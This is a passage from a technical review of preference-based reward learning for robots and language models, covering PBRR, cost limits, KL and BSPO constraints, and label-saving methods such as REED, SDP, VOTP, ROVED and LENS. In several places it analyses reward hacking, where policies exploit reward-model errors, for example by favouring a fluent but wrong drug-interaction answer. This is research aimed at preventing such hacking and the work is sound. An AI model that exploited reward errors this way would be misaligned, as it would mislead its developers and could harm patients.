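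PBRR therefore adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. One keeps $g$ close to zero for both recordings when the hand-written reward already ranks the pair correctly. The other applies when that reward ranks the pair wrongly, and keeps $g$ close to zero for the preferred recording, so most of the change falls on the rejected one. This suits hand-written rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, an error that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say covers most known examples of reward hacking. Both penalties fade over time so that new preferences can still correct other kinds of error.

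PBRR did better than its reference policy on all four tasks. After two rounds of correction, it was well ahead of every alternative on three tasks and level with learning a reward from scratch on the driving task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. One alternative kept the faulty reward and constrained the learned policy to stay close to the reference policy. It did worse than PBRR because the reference policies weren't good enough. When the standard loss replaced PBRR's, the corrected reward overvalued the reference policy's poorer actions, as in the example.

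The paper claims that PBRR needs "substantially fewer preferences" to learn good policies, based on learning curves averaged over three runs, but the main results don't quantify the reduction. The preferences came from a simulated judge that had access to the true reward and compared complete recordings. On the insulin task, a recording lasts up to 5,760 steps, so comparing two would be demanding for a real doctor. Training for longer on the final corrected reward was harmless on the driving and pandemic tasks but eventually made the insulin policy worse, so PBRR doesn't always remove every flaw in the reward.

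Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the corrected reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free preferences based on regret, whereas the simulated judge made noisy choices based on summed reward. Another proof bounds how much reward the method loses while it learns, but it covers a variant, not used in the experiments, that sometimes compares other pairs of policies.

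### Learning a limit from preferences

A reward lets good qualities make up for bad ones. With enough weight on detail, a long answer about warfarin that gets a drug interaction wrong can outscore a short, correct one. Developers may prefer to have the policy maximise helpfulness while keeping its average cost, such as the risk of harm, below a set limit. They could learn the cost by asking judges which of two answers is safer and fitting the usual Bradley–Terry model to their choices.

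However, comparisons determine only differences in cost, so they can't show whether an answer is over the limit. Developers also need absolute judgements. They can ask people whether each answer is acceptable, or use a record of behaviour that people have accepted. For example, if pharmacists have approved 1,000 answers, developers could set the limit so that 99% of those answers fall below it.

Rare disasters cause a harder problem. Suppose a safe answer has a penalty of 0, a minor lapse 5 and a disaster 500. Almost every judge will say the lapse is safer than the disaster. If the gap between their penalties were only 3.5, a hundred judges would all agree just 5% of the time, so a unanimous result is evidence of a larger gap. But gaps of 10 and 495 would both produce unanimity almost every time, so the labels can't be used to distinguish between them.

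The fitted gap then depends mostly on how the developers keep the model from giving extreme scores. Suppose the gap is 5, so the disaster has a learned cost of 10. A policy that causes a disaster in 1% of its answers has an average learned cost of 0.1, well under a limit of 1, but its true average cost is 5. When developers use a reward only to pick the better of two answers, an error of this size may not matter, because the order is still right. But a limit on the average depends on the size of the worst costs, and the labels provide the least information about that.

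Developers can instead limit the learned reward itself. Constrained PPO, one of the methods Dai and colleagues compared with BSPO, uses trial runs to find the learned reward at which the gold score starts to fall, then holds the learned reward near that level. In their experiments, the learned reward stayed near the limit but the gold score kept changing. A good answer and one that exploits an error in the learned reward can score the same, so the reward's level alone doesn't distinguish them.

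### Good answers outside the record and bad ones inside it

KL penalties, BSPO and IBL all treat familiar behaviour as safer than unfamiliar behaviour. That is a reasonable default when the reward model has no information about an unfamiliar answer, but it's wrong in two kinds of case.

An unfamiliar answer can be better than any in the record. If every answer that the judges saw either allowed ibuprofen or simply warned against it, an answer that first asks about the patient's kidneys and other medicines might count as unfamiliar under all three methods. The reward model's score may still carry some information about that answer's quality, since the model was right on 58–62% of the unsupported pairs in Dai and colleagues' test. BSPO discards that information, whereas a KL penalty or IBL would allow the answer if its score were high enough to outweigh the penalty. New questions raise a similar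 difficulty. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may not be reliable on any answer to an unfamiliar prompt.

Flaws inside the record are probably the more serious problem. Even on supported answers, the reward model disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time. The long warfarin answer is in the preference data, and hurried judges preferred it. If the reference model writes the long and short answers equally often, a policy that gives the long one 98% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.6 nats. BSPO imposes no penalty, because every token is supported. IBL may impose very little, and MOP wouldn't flag the answer, because it resembles many that the reference model already gives.

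These constraints are best suited to preventing late, conspicuous reward hacking, in which answers become repetitive, evasive or far too long. They can't correct a preference for the wrong answer that was in the labels from the start. Strengthening them makes this problem worse in one respect, because it keeps the policy closer to a reference model that may share the judges' mistake.

PBRR depends much less on the premise. It doesn't require the policy to resemble the reference policy, and it uses human judgements where the two behave differently instead of assuming that the reference is right. In a further experiment, it still matched or beat the alternatives with a randomly initialised reference policy, which there is no reason to consider safe. The reference only has to provide a useful contrast. The drawback is that someone has to judge each new kind of behaviour, while a penalty works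 without further labels.

Developers can check the premise on their own policy with a modest number of labels. Suppose MOP flags 5% of a medical assistant's answers. A pharmacist could judge 100 flagged answers and 100 unflagged ones without knowing which are which. If 60 of the flagged answers and 5 of the unflagged ones contain serious errors, the detector is informative. But unflagged answers are 19 times as common, so they would still account for about 60% of all serious errors.

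## Using unlabelled behaviour to learn from fewer labels

A robot in training produces far more behaviour than people can judge. The unjudged recordings contain no information about what people want, but they show how the world works and which behaviours resemble each other. A reward model trained on these recordings first has less left to learn from the labels.

The reward model can learn from unlabelled recordings how actions change the world. Developers can guess labels for some recordings, for example by giving the lowest possible reward to behaviour they know is poor. They can also copy human labels to behaviour that looks similar. Each approach relies on an assumption beyond the human labels, and reduces the number of labels needed only where that assumption holds.

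### Learning what actions do

Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) propose REED in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary reward network for a robot scores each moment using only the robot's state and action, not what happens next. REED also trains part of the network to predict the next state. This task needs no labels, so it uses every step the robot has taken, including those nobody judged.

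The network predicts a representation of the next state instead of the state itself. If $\hat y$ is the prediction and $y$ represents the state that followed, one version of REED minimises

$$L = -\cos(\hat y, y),$$

which is lowest when the two vectors point the same way. The reward is a weighted sum of the features that the network learns from this task. If two leg movements have the same effect, they should get similar features, so a label on one also affects the score of the other.

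The network can cheat by giving every state the same representation, which makes every prediction perfect and useless. It did this on tasks where states look much alike. A second version therefore asks the network to pick the true next state from a set of candidates $y_k$. Simplified slightly, its loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\hat y,\,y)/T}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\hat y,\,y_k)/T}},$$

where $T$ is a constant. Identical representations would make all the candidates equally likely, so the loss would stay high.

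The researchers added REED to PEBBLE, a method in which the robot explores before it receives any feedback. A computer program supplied all the labels. The table shows reward as a share of what a policy trained on the true reward earned. This share is averaged over training, so faster learning also raises it.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED (cosine), 50 labels | REED (candidates), 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
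|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah running | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) claim in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* that 50 labels with REED match 500 without it on these tasks. That is true only of four-legged walking, although two-legged walking comes close. Even the four-legged result is uncertain, because the later paper's table lists 0.31 for the candidates version and 0.83 for a rival method, while its abstract still lists 83% for REED. The two table entries may be swapped.

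The savings were smaller when a robot arm handled objects. On a button-pressing task, REED did as well with 2,500 labels as PEBBLE did with 5,000. On a sweeping task, it did better with 5,000 than PEBBLE did with 10,000. REED also helped less when the researchers combined it with a different base method.

The gain seems to come from learning how the world changes. When the robot learned from images, a different unlabelled task that used altered copies of those images barely improved two-legged walking with 50 labels.

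### Starting from behaviour known to be poor

*Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) presents Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), a four-step method that uses recordings of failed behaviour.

1. Let a robot act at random for 50,000 steps, and label every step with the lowest reward the task allows.
2. Train the reward model to reproduce these labels.
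3. Put the same steps in the robot's memory and let it practise briefly, so that its behaviour changes.
4. Start collecting preferences as usual.

Early in ordinary training, both clips in a comparison often show a robot flailing. An untrained reward model gives flailing an arbitrary score, and people have to use labels to correct it. With SDP, flailing starts with a low score, and the first comparisons show new behaviour.

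Some random steps are useful by accident, so their labels are wrong. Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting bias was low. The bias could be larger on a task where a random policy often takes useful steps.

Adding SDP to four existing methods on nine simulated tasks significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. A computer program provided the labels. Each method received the same number of labels with and without SDP, so the results show that SDP can produce better policies for the same labelling effort, but not how many labels it saves.

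Muslimani and Taylor also tested SDP with 16 people, who gave 40 preferences on one simple balancing task or 48 on another. SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on both. The researchers chose tasks that need few preferences, so the study doesn't show whether people could teach a harder task this way.

### Scripted judges and people

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half tested their methods with people other than the authors. Most robot studies use a scripted judge, a program that reads the task's true reward and selects the clip with the larger total reward.

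Researchers can make a scripted judge less perfect. *RIME* (2024) describes judges that call close pairs equal, skip pairs in which neither clip achieves much, give more weight to the end of a clip, or reverse some labels at random. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark built on such judges, found that existing methods often did poorly when some labels were wrong. But on hard tasks, a judge that called close pairs equal or skipped pairs was more useful than one that always gave the exact preference.

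Human labels differ from scripted ones in more than their error rate. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people mislabelled 5–10% of comparisons, which mattered little in most games but did significant damage in one. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that human and scripted labels often differed. In one maze, a person considered which way the robot was heading, which the script did not take into account. Scripted labels also follow the summed-reward model, although Knox and colleagues found that regret fits human preferences better.

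*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compares scripted labels with labels from a crowd on three simulated tasks. Performance was higher with human labels early in training and with scripted labels at the end. The paper finds scripted labels a good substitute for human ones only in some circumstances, but concludes that they are good enough for developing methods.

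Scripted judges may therefore show which of two methods is better, but their label counts are a poor guide to how much effort people would need to put in. Judges whose choices carry half as strong a signal need to provide about four times as many labels, according to the rule from Xing's analysis.

### Copying labels to similar videos

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with ten labelled pairs of clips and guess labels for thousands more. Their method, VOTP, uses a model pretrained on videos of everyday human activities to turn each clip into a vector. It then uses optimal transport to match unlabelled clips with labelled ones, minimising the total distance between them while giving every clip the same total weight.

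Suppose there is one labelled pair, in which clip $b$ beat clip $a$, and two unlabelled clips, $u$ and $v$. The algorithm splits a total weight of 1 as follows.

| | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ (lost) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $b$ (won) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The evidence that $v$ beats $u$ is the weight for matching $u$ with the loser and $v$ with the winner, minus the weight for the reverse matching. That is $0.4\times0.4 - 0.1\times0.1 = 0.15$. A perfect match would give $0.5\times0.5 = 0.25$, so the normalised score is $0.15/0.25 = 0.6$. VOTP sums this evidence over all the labelled pairs and keeps a guessed label only if the score is far enough from zero.

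The equal weights prevent one labelled clip from matching every unlabelled clip, but they also put half the total weight on winning clips, even if nearly all the unlabelled clips show failures.

Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on fixed datasets of simulated behaviour. A script supplied the labels for all but one task. They used human labels for that task because scripted ones didn't work even in large numbers. The table shows average scores for four locomotion tasks and average success rates for four manipulation tasks.

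| Training signal | Locomotion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labels | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| 10 labels plus guessed labels (VOTP) | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| Judge's labels on all pairs | 92.4 | 73.1% |
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |

(The paper prints 80.1% for manipulation with the judge's labels on all pairs, but the four task results average 73.1%.)

VOTP's guessed labels were therefore almost as useful as thousands of labels from the judge. Without them, the same learner needed roughly 50–100 labels on locomotion and about 1,000 on manipulation to match the true reward. Simpler ways of copying labels from similar clips did worse.

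These datasets already contain some good behaviour, so the reward only has to distinguish it from the rest. Ten labels alone were enough to nearly solve one of the locomotion tasks. Luu and colleagues also tested VOTP on a real robot arm with human labels. The robot lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts after 5 labels and opened a drawer in 7 of 10 after 10 labels. Without guessed labels, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts on each task. The differences are encouraging, but ten attempts are too few to measure them well.

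### Asking only about doubtful pairs

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, a method that gets cheap labels from a description of the task. A small vision-language model measures how well each image in a clip matches a phrase such as "open the door", and ROVED labels the clip with the higher total match as the better of the two. These labels alone are too coarse to train a robot, so ROVED sends some pairs of clips to a more expensive judge.

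Like the method of Xu and colleagues, ROVED uses the reward model to decide which cheap labels to keep, which to reverse and which pairs to send to the expensive judge. It reverses a label only if the reward model gives that label less than a 0.1% chance of being correct. The vision-language model learns from the expensive judge's answers and also from unlabelled steps, by predicting which action led from one image to the next. Without this prediction task, the robot eventually performed worse.

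On most of eight simulated manipulation tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many expensive labels. It needed 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When the vision-language model had already learned a related task, ROVED needed up to 90% fewer, with 2,500 labels instead of 25,000. The 2,500 doesn't appear to include labels used for the related task.

The expensive judge could be a person, but Ghosh and colleagues report no human labelling. In one set of tests, the judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ROVED halved the number of questions Gemini had to answer. The results support using fewer expensive labels, but they don't show how well ROVED works when human labels are inconsistent.

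### Invented pairs for language models

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, apply a related idea to language models. Their method, LENS, makes slightly altered copies of the answers people have judged, and uses no extra behaviour. A language model turns each answer into a vector, and a small network compresses that vector to 16 numbers. LENS adds noise to these numbers and converts them back into a full-size vector. Tao, Du and Li assume that the copy of a preferred answer is still better than the copy of a rejected one.

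Tao and colleagues prove that this order survives if the original gap in reward is large enough. For an ideal reward function, the gap between the copies is at least

$$\text{original gap} - O(\sigma\sqrt{d}) - O(\epsilon),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ is the number of compressed dimensions and $\epsilon$ is the error from compressing and restoring the vector. The constants hidden in $O$ depend on how quickly the reward changes as the vector moves. Too little noise produces near-duplicates, and too much can reverse the preference. In the experiments, a variance of 0.01 worked better than 0.001 or 1.

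The researchers started with 1,000 pairs from each of two human preference datasets. They used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers and scored the choices with a gold reward model. Expanding the data eightfold raised the score from 1.43 to 2.20 on the first dataset and from 0.78 to 1.48 on the second. Writing new answers and labelling them with an existing reward model raised the score to at most 1.93 on the first and 1.23 on the second.

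The altered copies can't add information about what people want, because LENS makes them from the same labels. They can only make the reward model less likely to give similar answers very different scores. Real labels still worked better in one comparison on the first dataset, where 1,000 real pairs scored 1.43 and 100 pairs expanded fourfold scored 0.93.

### When a small difference decides everything

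Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a table. In one clip the cup lands just inside the edge. In another it lands a centimetre further out, falls and breaks. The two clips look almost the same until the end, but only the first is a success.

VOTP would probably match both clips with the same labelled examples. The pair would then score close to zero and VOTP would discard it, so the reward model would learn nothing about the edge. Comparing the dropped cup with a robot that never moves could cause a worse error. If the only labelled pair shows a safely placed cup beating a motionless robot, the clip of the dropped cup would resemble the winning clip more than the motionless robot does. With matching weights of 0.45 and 0.05, VOTP would score the new pair at 0.8 and confidently prefer the clip with the broken cup.

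ROVED might not request human feedback on the two cups either. Suppose the largest loss among recently trusted pairs is 0.5. ROVED's cut-off is then at least 0.94, so it keeps any label from the vision-language model to which the reward model assigns a probability above about 39%. If the reward model rates the two clips equally, it assigns either label 50%, so ROVED would keep the vision-language model's label even if that model scored one clip only slightly higher than the other.

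SDP wouldn't help much, because a robot moving at random rarely gets a cup as far as the edge. REED is more likely to help, since predicting the next state depends on whether the table supports the cup. But it can only help if the robot has dropped some cups during practice, and if drops are rare, ignoring the edge barely raises the average prediction error.

Language has the same problem. "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "You can't take ibuprofen with warfarin" differ only by "n't". If their vectors are close, the reward has to change sharply over a small distance. LENS's guarantee is weakest there, and its noise could move a copy of the safe answer towards the dangerous one. Human labels are most useful for pairs like this, which similarity-based methods tend to overlook.

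### From robot control to language models

The large reductions in labels seen in robot control probably won't carry over fully to language models. The robot studies mostly train small reward networks from scratch, so the network has to learn both what matters in a scene and what people want from the first labels. A language model has already learned from vast amounts of unlabelled text before anyone trains it as a reward model. In Tao and colleagues' tests with 1,000 pairs, a small network on top of fixed language-model vectors scored 1.43, almost as high as the 1.49 from retraining the whole model. A language model may therefore already have much of what REED adds for a robot.

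Assuming that some answers are poor also seems less useful for language. DeltaQwen relied on the similar assumption that a small model's answers were worse than a large model's, and it produced a poor reward model. Random movements are easy to recognise as failures, whereas a language model's harmful mistakes often appear in fluent answers.

Copying labels to similar examples has more support. Similar verified examples made Liu and colleagues' AI judges more accurate, and LENS improved reward models with five different language models. But LENS's main evidence comes from having its reward models pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. In a further test, GPT-4 compared a model fine-tuned on answers selected by LENS's reward model with a model that used text-based synthesis, and preferred the LENS model by 61% to 39%. Neither test shows how accurate the reward model would remain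 when a policy trains against it, or how many human labels LENS would save if people judged the result.
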